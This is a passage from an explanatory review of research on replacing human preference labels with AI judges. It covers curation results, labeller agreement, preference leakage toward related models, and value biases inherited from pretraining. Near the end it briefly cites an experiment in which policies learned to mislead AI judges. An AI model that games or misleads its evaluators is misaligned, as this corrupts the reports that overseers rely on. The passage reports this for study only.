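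The comparison was also unequal. People could use search and the leading models of the time, while the early rounds relied on AI judges from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini. The team added judges with web search only in the final stage, and says it couldn't afford to test AI-only curation with the newest reasoning models. So it isn't clear how much of the 3.2 points came from human judgement and how much from the tools.

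Stronger judges might well have done better. When all the annotation models voted directly on the benchmark questions, they averaged 86.0, about the same as the best standard Skywork-Reward-V2 model. They scored higher than that model on questions with checkable answers, but lower on those based on human votes.

The 0.1 also comes from a single round. Over eight rounds, AI-only curation achieved more, though still much less than the version with human guidance:

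| Data used for training | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| AI-only filtering | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| AI-only filtering, plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided filtering | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided filtering, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing a label should help only if the original was wrong. By the last round, adding pairs with reversed labels raised the score by 4.0 points with human guidance and 0.3 without it, so AI judges alone apparently discarded many pairs whose labels had been correct. The comparison may make the AI-only version look better than it is, because the reward model that helped with its filtering seems to have come from the human-guided pipeline.

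### Deciding which pairs need a person

A developer can send each pair to whichever labeller, human or AI, is likely to do better. Liu and colleagues had different labellers relabel pairs that people had already verified, and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Labeller | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
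| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

The original annotators used written guidelines and AI tools, so this standard favours labellers who work the same way. The verified examples also came from the same set of labels that the test was meant to reproduce.

People's advantage over AI judges was 13 points on subjective pairs and 6 on objective ones. If a quarter of a dataset were subjective, AI judges alone would agree with the standard 72% of the time. With a budget for human labels on a quarter of the pairs, giving people a random quarter would raise agreement to 74%, and giving them all the subjective pairs would raise it to 75%. The improvement is small because unaided people also disagree with the standard fairly often.

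Training a program to do the sorting requires pairs judged by several kinds of people. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, describes one such dataset, MultiPref. Two annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowdworkers judged each of its 10,461 pairs. After the researchers removed very long responses, about 26% of the individual judgements were ties. Routing a tie to a person doesn't produce a clear preference.

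### Using a few human labels to correct or extend the rest

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, so combining the labels didn't help. Skywork used its human labels to guide the AI judges and filter their output, which may be why the human labels had so much more effect there.

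Statistical correction is another way to give human labels more influence. Xia and colleagues have an AI judge relabel the human-labelled pairs to measure its errors, and they report better policies than from simply mixing the labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) also corrects AI labels with an outside check. One test used its method to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics with GRPO, with verified labels for only some of the data. The method beat the alternatives at every share of verified labels, and its lead was largest when those labels were scarcest. The gain may be smaller when the correction depends on human preferences, because a person's opinion of a story is a much less reliable check than a mathematics answer.

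Developers can also create extra preference pairs from the human labels they already have. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) does this without generating any text. A language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each embedding into 16 numbers and restore it. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before restoring them produces the embedding of a slightly different, imaginary response.

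The labels carry over, so variants of the preferred response count as better than variants of the rejected one. With three variants of each response, one labelled pair becomes 16. Tao and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that an ideal reward model would see a gap between the new responses of at least

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} \ge \Delta_{\text{original}} - O(\sigma\sqrt{d}) - O(\epsilon),$$

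where σ is the amount of noise, d is the number of compressed values and ε is the error in restoring the embedding. A clear preference survives a little noise, but a near-tie may end up with the wrong label.

Starting from 1,000 human-labelled pairs, this method improved reward models more than having language models write and label new responses, and it generated pairs 18 times as fast. It uses no AI judge, so a judge's biases can't enter the labels. But the new pairs are variations on the old ones, so they add no human preferences about kinds of response missing from the original 1,000.

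Combining labeling methods can yield more preference pairs for the same budget. In a worked example, Liu and colleagues assume that a pair costs 50 cents if humans verify it, 5 cents if AI judges label it using human examples, and 1 cent if it is filtered automatically. At those prices, $50,000 could buy either 100,000 human-verified pairs or a mix of 50,000 human-verified pairs, 200,000 AI-labeled pairs and 1.5 million automatically filtered pairs.

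### Judges that favour related models

Lambert notes that the same kind of AI judge now supplies preference labels and evaluates finished models. This is a problem if a judge prefers models that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the size of that preference.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained "student" models to imitate the answers. The three models then judged the students against each other. For each student, let W_own be its win rate according to the model it learned from, and W_other its win rate according to the other student's teacher. The leakage score for a pair of students is the average of

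$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar W}{\bar W}, \qquad \bar W = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}.$$

If two students are equally good but each wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

For students built on Mistral 7B, the score between GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the training data:

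| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between existing responses | 5.2% |

The experiment in the last row comes closest to replacing human labels. The students first learned from human-written examples, then from the judge's preferences through DPO. A score of 5.2% means that two equally good students would each win about 52.6% of the time with their own labeller as judge and 47.4% with the other. This effect is much smaller than when students imitate the judge's writing, but it is large enough to change which of two closely matched students wins. Longer training against a live judge might increase it, since the policy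 would have more chances to learn which responses the judge prefers.

Leakage wasn't universal. With GPT-4o and Llama as the pair, the leakage score was about zero for students built on Mistral and 1.7% for students built on Qwen. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' responses, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation. Style seems to account for a good part of the effect. Li and colleagues had another language model rewrite the responses to remove their characteristic style while keeping the meaning. This lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini. Removing distinctive formatting had a similar effect.

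A judge may also favour its own writing directly. GPT-4 ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which the study counts as GPT-4's students, ranked 1.33 places higher on average. Four models are too few to estimate the usual size of either bias reliably.

Human labels can reveal and partly correct an AI judge's bias toward related models. On pairs that people had judged, GPT-4 wrongly chose a related model's response 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected one. Changing the prompt didn't help, and asking for reasoning first lowered the difference only to 15.6 points. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3 points.

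### Values that come from pre-training

Even a reward model trained entirely on human labels can inherit preferences from its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues had ten leading reward models, built on Llama or Gemma, score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. On that question, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

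The pattern held more widely, with Llama-based models ranking words about individual achievement and freedom higher and Gemma-based models ranking words about relationships higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included an average of five about relationships and none about achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom.

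The researchers traced this to the language models themselves. If Gemma answers with a given word with probability p and Llama does so with probability q, they score the word as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

A positive score means that Llama is more likely than Gemma to use the word, and the first factor gives little weight to words that neither model is likely to use. If Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%, the score is 0.4 × log(1/3), or about −0.44. The researchers compared 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all of them. The gap mostly grew with model size.

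When the team trained its own reward models on both families with identical data, the difference persisted across different sources and amounts of preference data. Switching from AI to human labels therefore may not remove it. AI labels could add to it, because a language model with the same leaning would also be choosing the preferred responses, but the study doesn't measure that. It also doesn't show how strongly the bias affects full-length answers, where many other qualities matter.

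### Where replacement has been tested, and by whom

The best evidence that AI labels can replace human ones still comes from short summaries and chatbot replies, where people rated the policies. Mathematics and coding are also promising. Skywork's annotators found AI tools more efficient and reliable than people at checking such answers, and Liu, Shi and Sun cite work that used GPT-4o to reward correct medical answers. In these areas, though, the judge mostly checks whether an answer is right rather than predicting what people like.

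Skywork's dataset contains little subjective or non-English material. Information requests and coding make up 73% of it, creative writing 4.1% and role-play 0.4%, and over 95% of the pairs are in English. Annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where they couldn't decide. The curation results therefore provide little evidence about replacing human labels for fiction, other languages or questions on which groups of people disagree. None of the experiments in this section compares policies trained on AI labels with those trained on labels from professionals such as lawyers or doctors.

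Much of the research on reward models also uses AI in place of people to measure success. Six of the experiments in earlier sections, all from 2025 and 2026, used models to score open-ended responses. They include *RRC*, the creative writing study and the experiment in which policies learned to mislead judges.

Skywork compared its reward models with private human judgements, but it tested its trained policies on chat benchmarks that AI judges grade. Its curation tests averaged scores over several benchmarks, only one of which consists of ordinary users' votes. The 2.3 points gained from human curation therefore mainly reflect an improvement in picking answers that are correct, safe or better by a benchmark's standard, and only partly an improvement in predicting what people prefer.
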